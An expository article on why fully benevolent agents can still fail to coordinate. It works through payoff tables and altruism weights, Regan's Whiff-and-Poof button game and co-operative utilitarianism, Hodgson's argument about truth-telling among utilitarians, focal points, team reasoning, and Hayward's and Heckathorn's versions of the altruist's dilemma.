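# Coordination and Disagreement Among Fully Benevolent Agents

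## What full benevolence means and which conflicts it removes

The study of coordination among benevolent agents concerns the problems that remain when every agent wants only what is good for everyone. It draws on game theory, moral philosophy and welfare economics. Economists and political theorists usually start with self-interested agents instead, and ask how they manage to live together.

One famous answer is that full benevolence leaves very little trouble. James Madison gave it in *The Federalist 51* (1788), a newspaper essay defending the proposed constitution of the United States. (Alexander Hamilton also claimed the essay, but the internal evidence favours Madison.) Madison wanted each branch of government to have the means and the personal motive to resist the others. On his account, rival interests make up for a lack of better motives. He granted that needing such devices might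 reflect badly on human nature, but thought the same of government as a whole: "If men were angels, no government would be necessary." *Why Even Morally Perfect People Would Need Government* (Kavka 1995) denies that angels could do without government. Whether they could depends on what could still go wrong among agents who all mean well, and on what "meaning well" amounts to, which Madison left open.

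### Games, payoffs and equilibria

Game theory is the study of how the choices of several agents combine to produce outcomes that matter to them. It suits this subject because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* entry points out, the outcome may be one that none of them intended. A game has players, a set of strategies for each player, and payoffs. A payoff is a number for how good an outcome is for a particular player, and each player has one for every outcome.

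A payoff table shows this for two players. Suppose Ann and Bo want to spend the evening together but cannot reach each other by phone. Ann prefers football and Bo prefers ballet. In each cell, Ann's payoff comes first.

| | Bo goes to football | Bo goes to ballet |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann goes to football** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Ann goes to ballet** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Game theorists call this the Battle of the Sexes, and *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (Apt and Schäfer, 2011) uses it as a worked example. If both are at the football, neither can gain by leaving alone for the ballet, since Ann would drop from 2 to 0 and Bo from 1 to 0. The football evening is therefore a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only its own, and so is the ballet evening.

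An outcome is Pareto efficient when no other outcome would make somebody better off without making somebody else worse off. Both ways of spending the evening together are Pareto efficient, because switching from one to the other would make either Ann or Bo worse off. Spending the evening apart is not, because both of them would be better off with either way of meeting.

Neither friend has a dominant strategy, meaning a choice that is better than the alternatives whatever the other players do. A dominant strategy does exist, for example, in a game where four people have 10 coins each and may put any number of them into a pot. An organiser doubles the pot and divides it equally among the four. A player gets back half a coin for each coin they put in, so a player who cares only about their own coins does best to put in none, whatever the others do. If all four play this way, each ends with 10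 coins, but each would have had 20 if everyone had put in all their coins. The dominant strategies therefore lead to a Nash equilibrium that is not Pareto efficient.

The last notion is common knowledge. Something is common knowledge among players when they all know it, they all know that they all know it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of a class in which every student knows that the instructor will be late, though each may think that nobody else knows. When one student says it aloud, no one learns anything new about the instructor, but now they all know that they all know, and they can make plans on that basis.

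### Three kinds of benevolence

For two players, a single formula covers most of what people mean by caring about others. Each agent maximises

(1 − a) × own payoff + a × the other's payoff,

where a is the weight that the agent puts on the other. At a = 0 the agent is selfish. Between 0 and 1/2 it is partly altruistic: it cares about the other, but less than about itself. At a = 1/2 it is impartial and counts both payoffs equally, which comes to the same thing as maximising their sum, since halving every number changes no ranking. At a = 1 it is selfless and gives its own payoff no weight at all. With more than two players, an impartial agent maximises the sum of everyone's payoffs, its own included, and a selfless agent the sum of everyone else's.

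Milchtaich (2012), in *Comparative statics of altruism and spite*, traces the idea of such a weight to the economist Francis Edgeworth, who wrote of a "coefficient of effective sympathy" in 1881. Apt and Schäfer compare four ways of writing it, including the one above, and prove that all four are equivalent for weights below 1/2, with impartiality as their common limit. The equivalence fails above 1/2 because the other three versions cannot represent an agent that values others above itself.

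Impartiality differs from selflessness, though selflessness may sound more benevolent. A selfless agent would give up 5 units of its own well-being to bring someone else 1, leaving the two of them 4 units worse off in total. An impartial agent would refuse that trade, and would also refuse if the other person offered to give up 5 units to bring it 1.

If Ann and Bo both become selfless, they swap payoffs, so Ann now gets 1 from the football and 2 from the ballet, and Bo gets the reverse. Ann then wants the ballet for Bo's sake and Bo wants the football for Ann's, so they disagree as much as they did when both were selfish. If both become impartial instead, each evening together is worth 3 to each of them, so they have no conflict over which to choose.

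A line of algebra shows that this is general. Subtract Bo's weighted payoff from Ann's, and what remains is

(1 − 2a) × (Ann's own payoff − Bo's own payoff).

At a = 1/2, the gap between the two agents' payoffs is zero for every outcome of every game. This makes every game a common-payoff game, in which the agents have the same payoffs and so rank all outcomes identically. At a = 1 the factor is −1, so the gap returns to its original size with the opposite sign.

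Pure contests show this most clearly. In Matching Pennies, each of two players shows one side of a coin. One wins if the sides match, the other wins if they differ, and the loser pays the winner. The payoffs always add up to zero, so, as Apt and Schäfer note, giving each player a share of the total, however large, does not change the game. In the formula, partial altruism only shrinks the stakes, so a player at a = 0.49 still plays to win. Two selfless players would each play to lose, so they would still be in conflict. Only impartial players have no reason to care who wins. If full benevolence is meant to end conflicts of interest, then impartiality is the kind that does so.

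### The Prisoner's Dilemma among impartial agents

The standard test case is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised games of this structure at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker supplied the name and the story. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry, a prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells and offers each a deal. A suspect who confesses while the other stays silent goes free, and the silent one serves a long sentence. If both confess, both get early parole. If both stay silent, the prosecutor can convict them only on a minor charge. Staying silent counts as cooperating with the other suspect, and confessing counts as defecting. The table below gives each suspect 5 for going free alone, 3 for joint silence, 1 for joint confession and 0 for lone silence.

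| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose both suspects are selfish. If Column cooperates, Row gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If Column defects, Row gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection is dominant for Row, and by symmetry for Column, so each gets 1 when each could have had 3.

Now make them impartial, and replace each payoff by the sum of the two.

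| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 6, 6 | 5, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 5 | 2, 2 |

Row does better by cooperating whether Column cooperates (6 against 5) or defects (5 against 2). Cooperation is now the dominant strategy, and mutual cooperation, the best outcome, is now also the only equilibrium. The suspects need no contract, threat or trust, because an impartial agent should cooperate even if it expects the other to defect. The same holds in larger groups. In the game with the pot, each coin a player puts in produces two, so four impartial players will put in everything they have.

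Cooperation here does not require full impartiality. Against a cooperator, an agent that gives weight a to the other player's payoff gets 3 from cooperating and 5 × (1 − a) from defecting, so it will cooperate once a exceeds 0.4. Apt and Schäfer's measure gives the same threshold. They define a game's selfishness level as the smallest share of the total payoff that must be added to each player's own payoff to make a best outcome a Nash equilibrium. Here that share is what a defector gains (5 − 3 = 2) divided by what the pair loses (6 − 5 = 1), or 2, which converts to a weight of 0.4.

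The threshold is lower against a defector. Cooperation brings 5a and defection brings 1, so any weight above 0.2 is enough. Between 0.2 and 0.4, each suspect wants to cooperate if the other defects and to defect if the other cooperates. The game now has two equilibria, each with one cooperator and one defector, and the suspects have to settle which of them cooperates. Selfish suspects don't face this problem. *When Altruism Lowers Total Welfare* (Corts, 2006) shows that altruism can create coordination problems of this kind and can even lower total welfare. Milchtaich notes that biologists who study kin selection weight a full sibling's reproductive success at half of one's own, which is a weight of 1/3 in the formula and so falls within this range.

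When all agents are impartial, the best outcome is a Nash equilibrium in any game with finitely many outcomes, including the Prisoner's Dilemma. Some outcome in such a game has the highest sum of payoffs, and no agent can raise that sum by changing its own choice. The game may also have other equilibria, some of which may be worse.

### What the result takes for granted

The Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 is easy for impartial agents, but small changes to the game show how much this depends on its details.

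The original prisoner's dilemma has one best joint plan for impartial suspects, and each can find its part in that plan without considering what the other will do. If the payoff for lone defection rises from 5 to 7, selfish suspects face the same dilemma, but the combined payoffs become 6 for mutual cooperation, 7 when one cooperates and the other defects, and 2 for mutual defection. There are now two best plans, because either suspect could be the one who defects. Impartial suspects in separate cells don't mind which plan they follow, but they may fail to follow the same one. Ann and Bo have the same problem. Apt and Schäfer assign their game a selfishness level of 0 because its equilibria are already as good as they can be, but the two may still spend the evening apart. When several plans are equally good, agents with identical aims can each follow a different one and get a bad result.

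The suspects also share all the relevant information. Impartial agents need more of it than selfish ones do. According to the encyclopedia's entry on the dilemma, the selfish argument requires each player to know only its own payoffs. An impartial player must know everyone's to work out the total. Even that may not be enough if the payoffs are not common knowledge. Suppose both suspects have learned that lone defection yields 7, but each believes the other still has the old figure of 5. Each then expects the other to cooperate, since cooperation was dominant under the old figures. The best reply to a cooperator is now to defect, for a total of 7. Both therefore defect, and the total is 2, the worst in the table. When benevolent agents hold different information, the outcome can be bad for all of them even if each acts for the best on what it knows.

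Adding up the payoffs is itself a moral choice. The selfish dilemma requires only that each suspect can rank the outcomes for himself, but a sum requires comparing the suspects' gains on a common scale. Adding is also just one welfare function, meaning a rule for ranking outcomes by combining the well-being of everyone affected. In the version with 7, an agent who adds payoffs prefers that one suspect get 7 and the other nothing, while an agent who puts the worst-off person first prefers 3 each. Benevolent agents with different welfare functions can therefore oppose each other even when they agree on every fact and want nothing for themselves.

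Finally, the numbers in the table depend on a judgment about what is good for each prisoner. Freedom counts as good for a prisoner in the table, presumably because prisoners want it. A friend who thinks this prisoner would be better off confessing and serving his time would enter different numbers out of concern for him. Helpers who disagree about what is good for a person can work against each other, each for that person's sake.

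## Choosing the same plan when several would work

Impartial agents in a common-payoff game agree about which outcomes are best, but each controls only its own actions. If more than one plan would work well, each agent has to work out which plan the others are following while they try to work out which one it is following.

In the simplest case, several plans are equally good. Suppose two agents do well if they pick the same one of n options and badly otherwise, and nothing distinguishes the options. If both pick at random, they match with probability 1/n, however much good will they have. Ann and Bo, choosing between football and ballet, have a one in two chance of matching. Two friends choosing among ten cafés have a one in ten chance of meeting, and if a third friend also picks at random, the chance that all three meet is one in a hundred.

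Hayward (2023), in *Doing Our "Best"?*, points out that a third party who knows no more than the two agents can help them choose the same plan by naming an option at random, as long as each agent knows that the other has heard. The announcement gives each agent evidence about what the other will do, without making the option itself any better.

### Regan's two buttons

The philosopher Donald Regan showed in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980) that the difficulty remains even when one plan is plainly better than the rest. He imagines two agents, Whiff and Poof, who each have a button to push or leave alone. Neither can influence the other's choice. The numbers below give the value of the whole resulting state of the world, so they are the same for both agents.

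| | Poof pushes | Poof does not push |
|---|---|---|
| **Whiff pushes** | 10 | 0 |
| **Whiff does not push** | 0 | 6 |

Act-utilitarianism is the view that an act is right if and only if its consequences are at least as good as those of any other act open to the agent. If both agents push, both act rightly. If neither pushes, both also do what act-utilitarianism requires, because either agent would have lowered the total from 6 to 0 by pushing alone. Yet the total is 4 units lower than if both had pushed. This worse outcome is a Nash equilibrium, even though Whiff and Poof have identical aims and have made no mistake. Game theorists call a game with one good and one less good way of matching a Hi-Lo game.

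Regan deliberately leaves aside what the agents know or believe and asks only what follows if each in fact does the right act, so his argument differs from the old complaint that utilitarianism is hard to apply. He also separates two claims that he thinks earlier writers had confused. Everyone can always act rightly while producing the best joint result, but their all acting rightly does not guarantee that result.

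The game also has an equilibrium in which both agents choose at random. If Poof pushes with probability p, pushing is worth 10p to Whiff and holding back is worth 6(1 − p). The two are equal when p = 0.375. If both push with that probability, neither can gain by changing, and the expected value is 3.75. That is worse than the 6 they would get by holding back together, and slightly worse than the 4 they would get by tossing fair coins. It is the worst probability for both to use. It is also the threshold for Whiff's decision. He should push if he thinks the probability that Poof will push is above 0.375, and hold back if he thinks it is below.

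### Is it not obvious that both should push?

Most people think that two intelligent, well-meaning agents would of course both push. The philosopher J. L. Mackie defended act-utilitarianism this way, arguing that agents who know they are on the same side will act as if they had planned together. Regan agrees that it is in some sense obvious what Whiff and Poof should do. But he objects that the act-utilitarian principle plays no part in making it obvious, since they would also comply with it if both held back.

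A more careful argument uses probabilities, but it works only for some payoffs. Whiff has no idea what Poof will do, so he treats the two possibilities as equally likely. Pushing then has an expected value of 5 and holding back 3, so he pushes, and Poof reasons in the same way. Regan changes one payoff, so that the total is 5 when Whiff alone pushes. Whiff now expects 7.5 from pushing and 3 from holding back, so he pushes. Poof expects 5 from pushing and 5.5 from holding back, so he holds back. Together they get 5, although they would have got 10 if both had pushed and 6 if neither had.

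The reasoning is odd even in the original game, because Whiff starts by giving Poof a 50% chance of pushing but, if he assumes Poof reasons the same way, ends up certain that Poof will push. Hayward reports that the game theorists Michael Bacharach, Andrew Colman and Natalie Gold reject the argument as self-contradictory. Hayward thinks Whiff can avoid the contradiction by not crediting Poof with the same reasoning, though Whiff must then treat himself as a reasoner and Poof as a force of nature.

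In another argument, Whiff reasons that Poof always does the right act, which is to push if Whiff pushes and to hold back if Whiff holds back. Whiff concludes that pushing brings 10 and holding back brings 6. Regan replies that this requires Poof's choice to vary with Whiff's, and nothing in the example establishes that it does. Suppose Poof would hold back whatever Whiff did. If Whiff also holds back, Poof has still acted rightly. Whiff can rule out this possibility only by assuming that his own choice somehow determines Poof's. Poof may assume the same about Whiff, and then each choice determines the other, which Regan finds very paradoxical.

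Even if they agreed to push, both could break the agreement, and each would still have done the best act open to him, given what the other did. Regan doesn't deny that in practice two people who had just agreed to push would almost certainly do so. But he argues that an agreement works by changing what the parties expect of each other, and that their being act-utilitarians does not ensure this change.

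The difficulty also arises in large groups. Regan takes up an example from Gerald Barnes in which 1,000 people live under a tyrant. If 500 of them rise up without any planning, the tyrant falls. If fewer do, he has the rebels executed. As long as nobody moves, each person is right to stay at home, because a lone rebel would die without bringing him down. Jan Narveson suggested that somebody start the uprising by running through the streets with a gun. This might work if the others would take it as a signal. But if all 1,000 want to do what is best and each believes the others are selfish and frightened, they may well think the runner is a fool and stay at home.

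Peter Singer, another defender of act-utilitarianism, proposed giving each participant credit for a share of the joint result. This can lead people to join when their help isn't needed and to stay away when it is. Regan's example is a benefit that needs at least 60 of 100 people, each of whom could instead produce 1 unit alone. If the benefit is worth 110 units and 99 people are already taking part, the last person's share would be 1.1, so he joins, though his help adds nothing and the unit he could have produced alone is lost. If the benefit is worth 50 units and 59 people are taking part, the sixtieth person's share would be less than 1, so he stays away, though his help would secure the whole benefit.

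### Why no ranking of individual acts is enough

Regan proves that no conventional theory of right action can succeed where act-utilitarianism fails. He first sets a standard he calls adaptability. A theory is adaptable if the agents who satisfy it, however many there are, always produce the best result they jointly can, given what everyone else does. The standard applies whether one person satisfies the theory or everyone does.

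Regan describes the usual theories as "exclusively act-oriented". For any given behaviour by the other agents, each theory picks out one or more acts from the agent's list (here "push" and "hold back"). The agent satisfies the theory if and only if it does one of those acts, regardless of how it decided or what it believed.

The proof takes a few lines. Suppose a theory of this kind is adaptable, and suppose Poof holds back.

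1. The theory must count at least one of Whiff's two acts as satisfying it.
2. Pushing can't be that act. Whiff would then satisfy the theory and produce 0, when he could have produced 6.
3. So Whiff satisfies the theory by holding back, and needs to do nothing more.
4. By symmetry, Poof satisfies the theory by holding back when Whiff does.
5. If both hold back, then, both satisfy the theory, and together they produce 6 instead of 10. The theory is not adaptable after all.

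A perfect method for finding the right act would not help, because Whiff and Poof might both apply it correctly and both correctly conclude that they should hold back. The theory has to require something besides the act. Regan mentions some silly ways to do this. For example, a theory might require an agent who holds back to move his finger farther from the button than the other agent moves his. Two agents can't both do that, so they can both satisfy the theory only by pushing. This works, but the requirement has nothing to do with why pushing is a good idea, and Regan wanted one that made moral sense.

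### Co-operative utilitarianism

The extra demand in Regan's own theory is co-operation. Each agent should co-operate, with whoever else is co-operating, to produce the best result possible given the behaviour of everybody else. Regan breaks this into five steps:

1. The agent holds itself ready to do its part in a joint effort.
2. It identifies the others who are available to co-operate. They must be willing, understand the situation, and have correctly identified the other co-operators in turn.
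3. It finds out how everyone else is behaving, or how they would respond to what the co-operators do.
4. It works out the best joint plan for the co-operators in light of that behaviour.
5. It does its part in that plan.

If Whiff and Poof both follow these steps, each recognises the other as a co-operator. The best plan for the pair is to push, so both push. If Poof selfishly refuses to push, Whiff is a group of one, whose best plan is to hold back. Here the theory reduces to act-utilitarianism. Regan quotes Colin Strang's remark that if it takes two to launch a lifeboat, a lone volunteer can only stand and wait. The economist Roy Harrod had already had much the same idea when he suggested asking whether a practice would do enough good if only the people moral enough to join in took part.

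Co-operation in this sense requires true beliefs about each other as well as matching behaviour. Suppose Poof pushes because he wrongly thinks it will benefit him. Whiff, who knows this, pushes too, and they get their 10 units, but Regan would not say that they had co-operated. Co-operators must each correctly believe that the other means well, that the other knows this about them, and so on. Nobody can hold infinitely many beliefs, so Regan requires only the first few levels of belief, and no false beliefs at higher levels.

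The second step, identifying the co-operators, is the weak one. Whiff and Poof might each take the other for a non-co-operator, and both hold back. Regan admits that if this were consistent with his theory, the theory would have the same defect as act-utilitarianism. *Co-operative Utilitarianism* (2010), a blog post on Regan's book, takes identifying the co-operators to mean forming a true belief about who else will satisfy the theory. On that reading, each of them satisfies the theory only if the other does not. They can't both have satisfied it, so the theory passes Regan's test. But exactly one of them must have satisfied it, and since their situations are identical, nothing determines which. Jonathan Harrison had dismissed Harrod's version of the idea as either circular or self-contradictory. Regan spends two chapters arguing that it is neither, and concedes that his theory still has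 a defect, though he thinks no theory could do better.

Readers of the blog post raised the more practical objection that if the button works only for a moment, agents who must first identify each other will always be too late, while act-utilitarians might push in time. The post's author grants the problem but thinks it less serious, since these agents never turned down a better option. Regan's definition of adaptability excludes the effects of the decision process itself, so cases like this do not count against the theory by his own test. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested in the comments that the pair ought to push even though neither agent individually ought to. As the author replied, though, individuals make decisions, and Whiff still has to decide whether to push his own button.

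### Truth-telling among perfect utilitarians

D. H. Hodgson argued in 1967 that perfect act-utilitarians could not rely on conversation to settle on the same plan, because they would have no reason to tell each other the truth or keep their promises. MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics Handout 15* (2009) reconstructs the argument. A true statement does good only if the hearer believes it, so a utilitarian speaker has reason to tell the truth only if she thinks the hearer expects the truth. The hearer knows this, so he has reason to expect the truth only if he thinks she thinks he expects it. Each expectation depends on the other, so neither can form first. The same problem applies to promises, which are worth keeping only if somebody is counting on them.

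Communication has a similar structure to the coordination games above. Suppose a traveller asks whether there is a late train. He learns the answer if the speaker tells the truth and he believes her. He also learns it if she always says the opposite of the truth and he always believes the opposite of what she says. Both plans work equally well. There is also a bad equilibrium, in which she says yes or no at random and he ignores her. Neither can improve on this alone, because he would ignore a truthful answer and he can't learn anything from a random one.

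Singer replied that a question usually has one true answer and many false ones, so a speaker who tells the truth has a better chance of guiding the hearer well, even if the hearer is as likely to disbelieve as to believe. The MIT OpenCourseWare handout objects that some questions, like the traveller's, have only one false answer. Regan's deeper objection is that Singer assumes the hearer will take the remark as either true or false, when the hearer can just ignore it. Mackie thought a stranger about to bump into him would surely respond to a shout of "Go to your left!", because the shout could have no other purpose. Regan says that in a world without established speech, the stranger would do better to suppose that Mackie was shouting because he enjoyed the feeling in his throat.

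David Lewis, who had written a book on convention, gave a different reply in 1972. He argued that Hodgson had tacitly limited his utilitarians to the premises in the description of the example. Actual utilitarians would know more, and might know that people around them usually tell the truth. A hearer who knows this has reason to believe a speaker, so the speaker has reason to be truthful. Their reasons still depend on each other, but that dependence now sustains the practice of telling the truth.

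In *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, Adrian Piper objects that Lewis assumes what he needs to explain, as does Allan Gibbard, who had argued along similar lines. In a society whose members all publicly follow the principle of utility and nothing else, she argues, no precedent for truth-telling could arise. A proper answer to Hodgson would have to derive the practice from utilitarian reasoning alone. John Rawls suggested that people might keep their habits of honesty from before they all became utilitarians. Piper replies that they would have to suspend their old expectations until they had found out which acts were best under the new conditions.

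This last step seems too strong. Past honesty is evidence of present honesty unless someone now has a reason to stop being honest, and a benevolent speaker usually has none while hearers still expect the truth, except in cases like white lies. But Piper has a good case about how the practice begins. Mutual trust is stable among utilitarians once it exists, but so is mutual inattention, and the principle of utility does not by itself move people from inattention to trust. Regan similarly concludes that whether act-utilitarians should keep agreements depends on whether people generally do. Lewis's answer is therefore good enough for people who inherit a language and a history of using it honestly. Benevolent strangers with neither would first need some luck, or a habit that they did not get from utilitarianism. Even when everyone is honest, a sender may not know whether a message arrived.

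### Focal points

If reasoning about consequences leaves a tie, something outside the payoffs may break it. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people often coordinate on whatever stands out to all of them, which he called a focal point. He asked people where and when they would meet a stranger in New York if they could not arrange it beforehand. Most chose Grand Central Station, and nearly everyone chose noon. Two people choosing at random among so many possible places and times would almost never meet.

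It is harder to say why a rational agent should pick the option that stands out. Whiff has reason to do so only if Poof will, and Poof is in the same position. David Gauthier proposed that the agents redescribe their options, so that instead of choosing between "football" and "ballet" they choose between "go for whatever stands out" and "pick at random". If both go for what stands out, they are certain to meet. If either picks at random, they have an even chance, so going for what stands out is clearly better. But this description leaves out going for what does *not* stand out, which would work just as well if both did it. Once that option is included, the two are tied again. In his theory of focal points, the economist Robert Sugden looked for the rule that would serve both players best if both followed it. That seems more promising, though the players are then no longer asking only what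 each should do alone.

Focal points are also better suited to ties than to Hi-Lo games. Hayward accepts that an agent with equally strong reasons for two options may rationally pick the more noticeable one. In Regan's game the options are not equally good, and the more noticeable one could be the worse one. For example, if holding back is the custom, each agent may well expect the other to hold back.

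### What if everyone did this?

Another proposal adapts Immanuel Kant's idea that one should act only as one could want everybody to act. Under this rule, an agent chooses the act that would have the best results if everyone in its position did the same. The result is 10 if Whiff and Poof both push and 6 if both hold back, so each pushes without having to predict what the other will do. The rule works well when everyone follows it but can be disastrous when some do not. Regan points out that the utilitarian form of the rule, called utilitarian generalization, requires Whiff to push even when Poof does not, for a total of 0.

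It can fail in a world of followers too, when the best plan needs people to do different things. Regan gives this example:

| | Poof pushes | Poof does not push |
|---|---|---|
| **Whiff pushes** | 3 | 4 |
| **Whiff does not push** | 4 | 0 |

If both must do the same thing, they can achieve at most 3, by both pushing. The best plan, worth 4, is for exactly one of them to push. J. J. C. Smart suggested that in cases like this each should choose at random, using whatever probability it would be best for everyone to use. Here each would push with probability 0.8, which raises the expected value to 3.2, still below 4. The rule also doesn't tell Ann and Bo where to go, because everyone going to the football would be just as good as everyone going to the ballet.

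### Berge equilibrium

Some economists instead use the Berge equilibrium, an idea that goes back to the mathematician Claude Berge. Unlike a Nash equilibrium, which concerns changes in a player's own choice, a Berge equilibrium requires that no player's payoff would rise if the *other* players changed theirs. Each player is already getting as much support from the others as they can give, and some economists have built accounts of institutions on this kind of mutual support. The idea works well in the selfish Prisoner's Dilemma, where mutual cooperation is a Berge equilibrium because each suspect would only lose if the other switched to defecting, while mutual defection is not, because either suspect would be better off if the other cooperated.

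For two impartial agents, though, the Berge equilibria are the same as the Nash equilibria, and they still include the one where neither pushes. The agents' payoffs are identical, so a change by Poof raises Whiff's payoff exactly when it raises Poof's own.

Berge equilibrium can do better with three or more agents, since all the agents but one may now change their choices together. Suppose three agents get 10 if at least two of them push, 6 if nobody does and 0 if only one does. "Nobody pushes" is a Nash equilibrium, because a single agent who pushed would bring the payoff down to 0. It is not a Berge equilibrium, because any two agents could raise the third's payoff to 10 by pushing together. The concept therefore excludes this bad equilibrium, but it would not if reaching 10 took all three agents and one or two pushes yielded 0. Even where it excludes the bad outcomes, it only tests outcomes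 that agents have already reached and does not explain how one agent should choose while the others' choices are still unknown.

### Team reasoning

Bacharach, Gold and Sugden developed team reasoning, the proposal that most naturally fits the button case. An agent who reasons this way asks "what should we do?", finds the best joint plan, and does its part in it. Whiff compares what he and Poof could do together, sees that pushing is best, and pushes, without first predicting what Poof will do. People who find it obvious that both should push probably have this reasoning in mind. In Regan's second table, the two agents can use team reasoning to work out that exactly one of them should push, but not which one. Nor does it solve Ann and Bo's problem. When the best plans tie, a team still needs a focal point or a message to choose between them.

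A more serious problem arises when the other agent may not be reasoning as a team member. If Whiff pushes and Poof does not, they get 0. Whiff could protect himself by pushing only if he thinks it at least 37.5% likely that Poof will push. But he is then predicting Poof's behaviour and choosing the best response, as act-utilitarians do, so neither of them pushing is again an equilibrium. Regan's five steps are in effect team reasoning with a check on who belongs to the team, and his theory runs into difficulty with that check.

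### Hayward's two kinds of reason

Hayward thinks that utilitarians should stop trying to choose between individual and team reasoning, and accept that people have reasons of both kinds. His example is Henry, a young man who wants to do as much good as he can. Henry believes that certain political reforms would do more good than anything else, but only a large campaign could achieve them, and he sees little sign of one. An organisation that advises altruists tells him to take a well-paid job and give to effective charities. This seems sensible until he realises that many capable people like him have followed the same advice. If they had all gone into politics, the campaign would probably have succeeded.

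Hayward calls this the "altruist's dilemma". In his sense, altruists who each choose the best act open to them individually end up with a worse result than they could have reached by each doing their part in the best joint plan. (The sociologist Douglas Heckathorn uses the phrase differently, for cases where altruism itself creates a dilemma that selfish agents would not face.)

Henry's case responds to a dispute about effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to find out how individuals can do the most good. Critics such as the philosopher Amia Srinivasan say it neglects political change. Brian Berkey replies that if political change does more good, the movement's principles already favour it, and if it doesn't, there is no reason to pursue it. Hayward thinks this reply overlooks that the value of joining a campaign depends on who else will join. Act-utilitarians can't tell whether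 politics is their best option until they know what other act-utilitarians will conclude, and the others are waiting for the same information.

Guessing at even odds does badly here, although it worked for Whiff and Poof. Suppose the reform needs 60 people out of 100, as in Regan's example of the shared benefit. Henry's help is decisive only if exactly 59 of the other 99 join. If each of them is as likely to join as not, the chance of that is a little over 1%. Henry should therefore choose charity unless the reform is worth about 80 times what he could achieve that way. If everyone reasons like this, they all choose charity and the reform fails.

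The advisers cannot fix this by simply telling everyone to go into politics, because Hayward has stipulated that Henry and his peers follow advice only if they can see that it is rational. He adds an argument about what morality requires. Utilitarian reasons are the same for everyone, so if it would be best for the advisers to get Henry to pursue politics, Henry already has most reason to pursue it. Hayward concludes that Henry must have reasons that act-utilitarianism leaves out, and he identifies them as team reasons.

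But team reasons are good ones to follow only if enough other people follow them. If Henry tries to predict whether they will, he is reasoning as an act-utilitarian again. If he uses team reasoning to decide whether to use team reasoning, he will go into politics even if nobody else does. Hayward calls this the problem of higher-order coordination and doubts that more reasoning can solve it. In his view, "the reasons that lead to the best outcome" can mean either the reasons that would be best for all moral agents to follow together or the reasons that are best for one agent given what it can predict about the rest. He thinks both are genuine, and that when they conflict there may be no single fact about what Henry ought to do.

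An act-utilitarian can resist part of this. If Henry could count on his peers to campaign, he should campaign too on act-utilitarian grounds, so his case has two equilibria, as Regan's does. Charity is the right individual choice only if he is pessimistic about the others, and Hayward grants in a note that without even-odds guessing, act-utilitarian reasons don't settle which he should choose. That is still enough for Hayward's main argument, which requires only that act-utilitarian reasons sometimes fail to support the best joint plan.

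Hayward's remedy is to make co-operation predictable. If people co-operated by default in certain matters, Henry could count on his peers, and his individual reasons and team reasons would both favour joining them. Hayward thinks this requires organisation, a sense of solidarity, and social and legal sanctions. The sanctions are for altruists as well as egoists, because a well-meaning person who considers only the effects of his own act may leave the common effort whenever he sees something better to do. At the end, Hayward calls it "genuinely unclear" what Henry should do, since that society does not yet exist. He leans towards politics, hoping that reform might spare later altruists the same dilemma.

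## How altruism can create a dilemma that selfish agents would not face

Henry and his peers did less good than they could have done together, but nothing suggests that selfish people in their place would have done more. In other situations, altruism itself leaves a group of altruists worse off than egoists who face the same choices. Heckathorn's version of the altruist's dilemma is a game of this kind.

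### Agents who serve only others

In *The Dynamics and Dilemmas of Collective Action*, Heckathorn (1996) constructs this game by swapping the two middle payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma. A lone defector still gets 5 and a lone cooperator 0, but each player now gets 3 if both defect and only 1 if both cooperate.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 1, 1 | 0, 5 |
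| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 3, 3 |

If both agents are selfish, both defect, since defecting is better for each whatever the other does. Each gets 3, and their total of 6 is the highest in the table, so they face no dilemma.

Two selfless agents do face a dilemma. Row cares only about what Column gets. If Column cooperates, Column gets 1 if Row cooperates and 0 if Row defects. If Column defects, Column gets 5 if Row cooperates and 3 if Row defects. Row therefore cooperates either way, Column reasons in the same way, and each ends up with 1. In terms of what each agent values, this is an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma with the two actions swapped. Neither will defect, although each would prefer that both did, because the other would then get 3 instead of 1.

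Impartial agents, who maximise the total payoff, defect whatever they expect of each other, because the total is 6 if both defect, 5 if one does and 2 if neither does. Each then gets 3. Heckathorn's dilemma therefore arises for agents who serve only others, but not for impartial ones. If an agent gives weight a to the other's payoff and 1 − a to its own, cooperation becomes dominant only when a exceeds 0.8, which means caring about the other more than four times as much as about itself.

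Heckathorn derives the game from contributions to a collective good, a benefit that people share whether or not they paid for it. When the good is worth more than it costs, potential contributors face a Prisoner's Dilemma. If its value falls below its cost, the group would be better off without it, and the game becomes an altruist's dilemma. This happens in the game with the pot of coins if the organiser stops doubling the pot and instead keeps a fifth of it as a fee. Four players who each put in 10 coins now get back 8 each. Selfish players put in nothing, and neither do impartial ones, because each coin put in returns only 0.8 of a coin to the group. But the other three players receive 0.6 of a coin for each coin a player puts in, so a selfless player puts in everything. Selfish players can also end up with 8 coins each if they have power over one another, since each gains when the others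 pay in and may press them to do so.

Heckathorn gives the example of holiday presents. The older members of his extended family decided that the adults were spending too much on each other, so they had each adult draw one name from a hat and buy a present only for that person. *Ethics, Evolution, and Games among Neighbors* (Bergstrom, 2009) describes a similar case, in which two friends each consider spending $80 on a bottle of scotch that the other values at $60. A friend who gives but receives nothing loses $80, and one who only receives gains $60. If both give, each is $20 worse off than if neither had.

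Bergstrom uses the game to separate two versions of the Golden Rule. Friends who follow "Love thy neighbour as thyself" count both payoffs equally, so they keep their money. Friends who follow "Do unto others as you would have them do unto you" each give the scotch, because each would like to receive it. In another of his games, a coin toss gives one neighbour $100 and the other $20, and each may give the other any amount. If an extra dollar does more for the poorer neighbour, neighbours who love each other as themselves end up with $60 each. Neighbours who treat each other as they would like to be treated both hand over everything, so they simply swap prizes.

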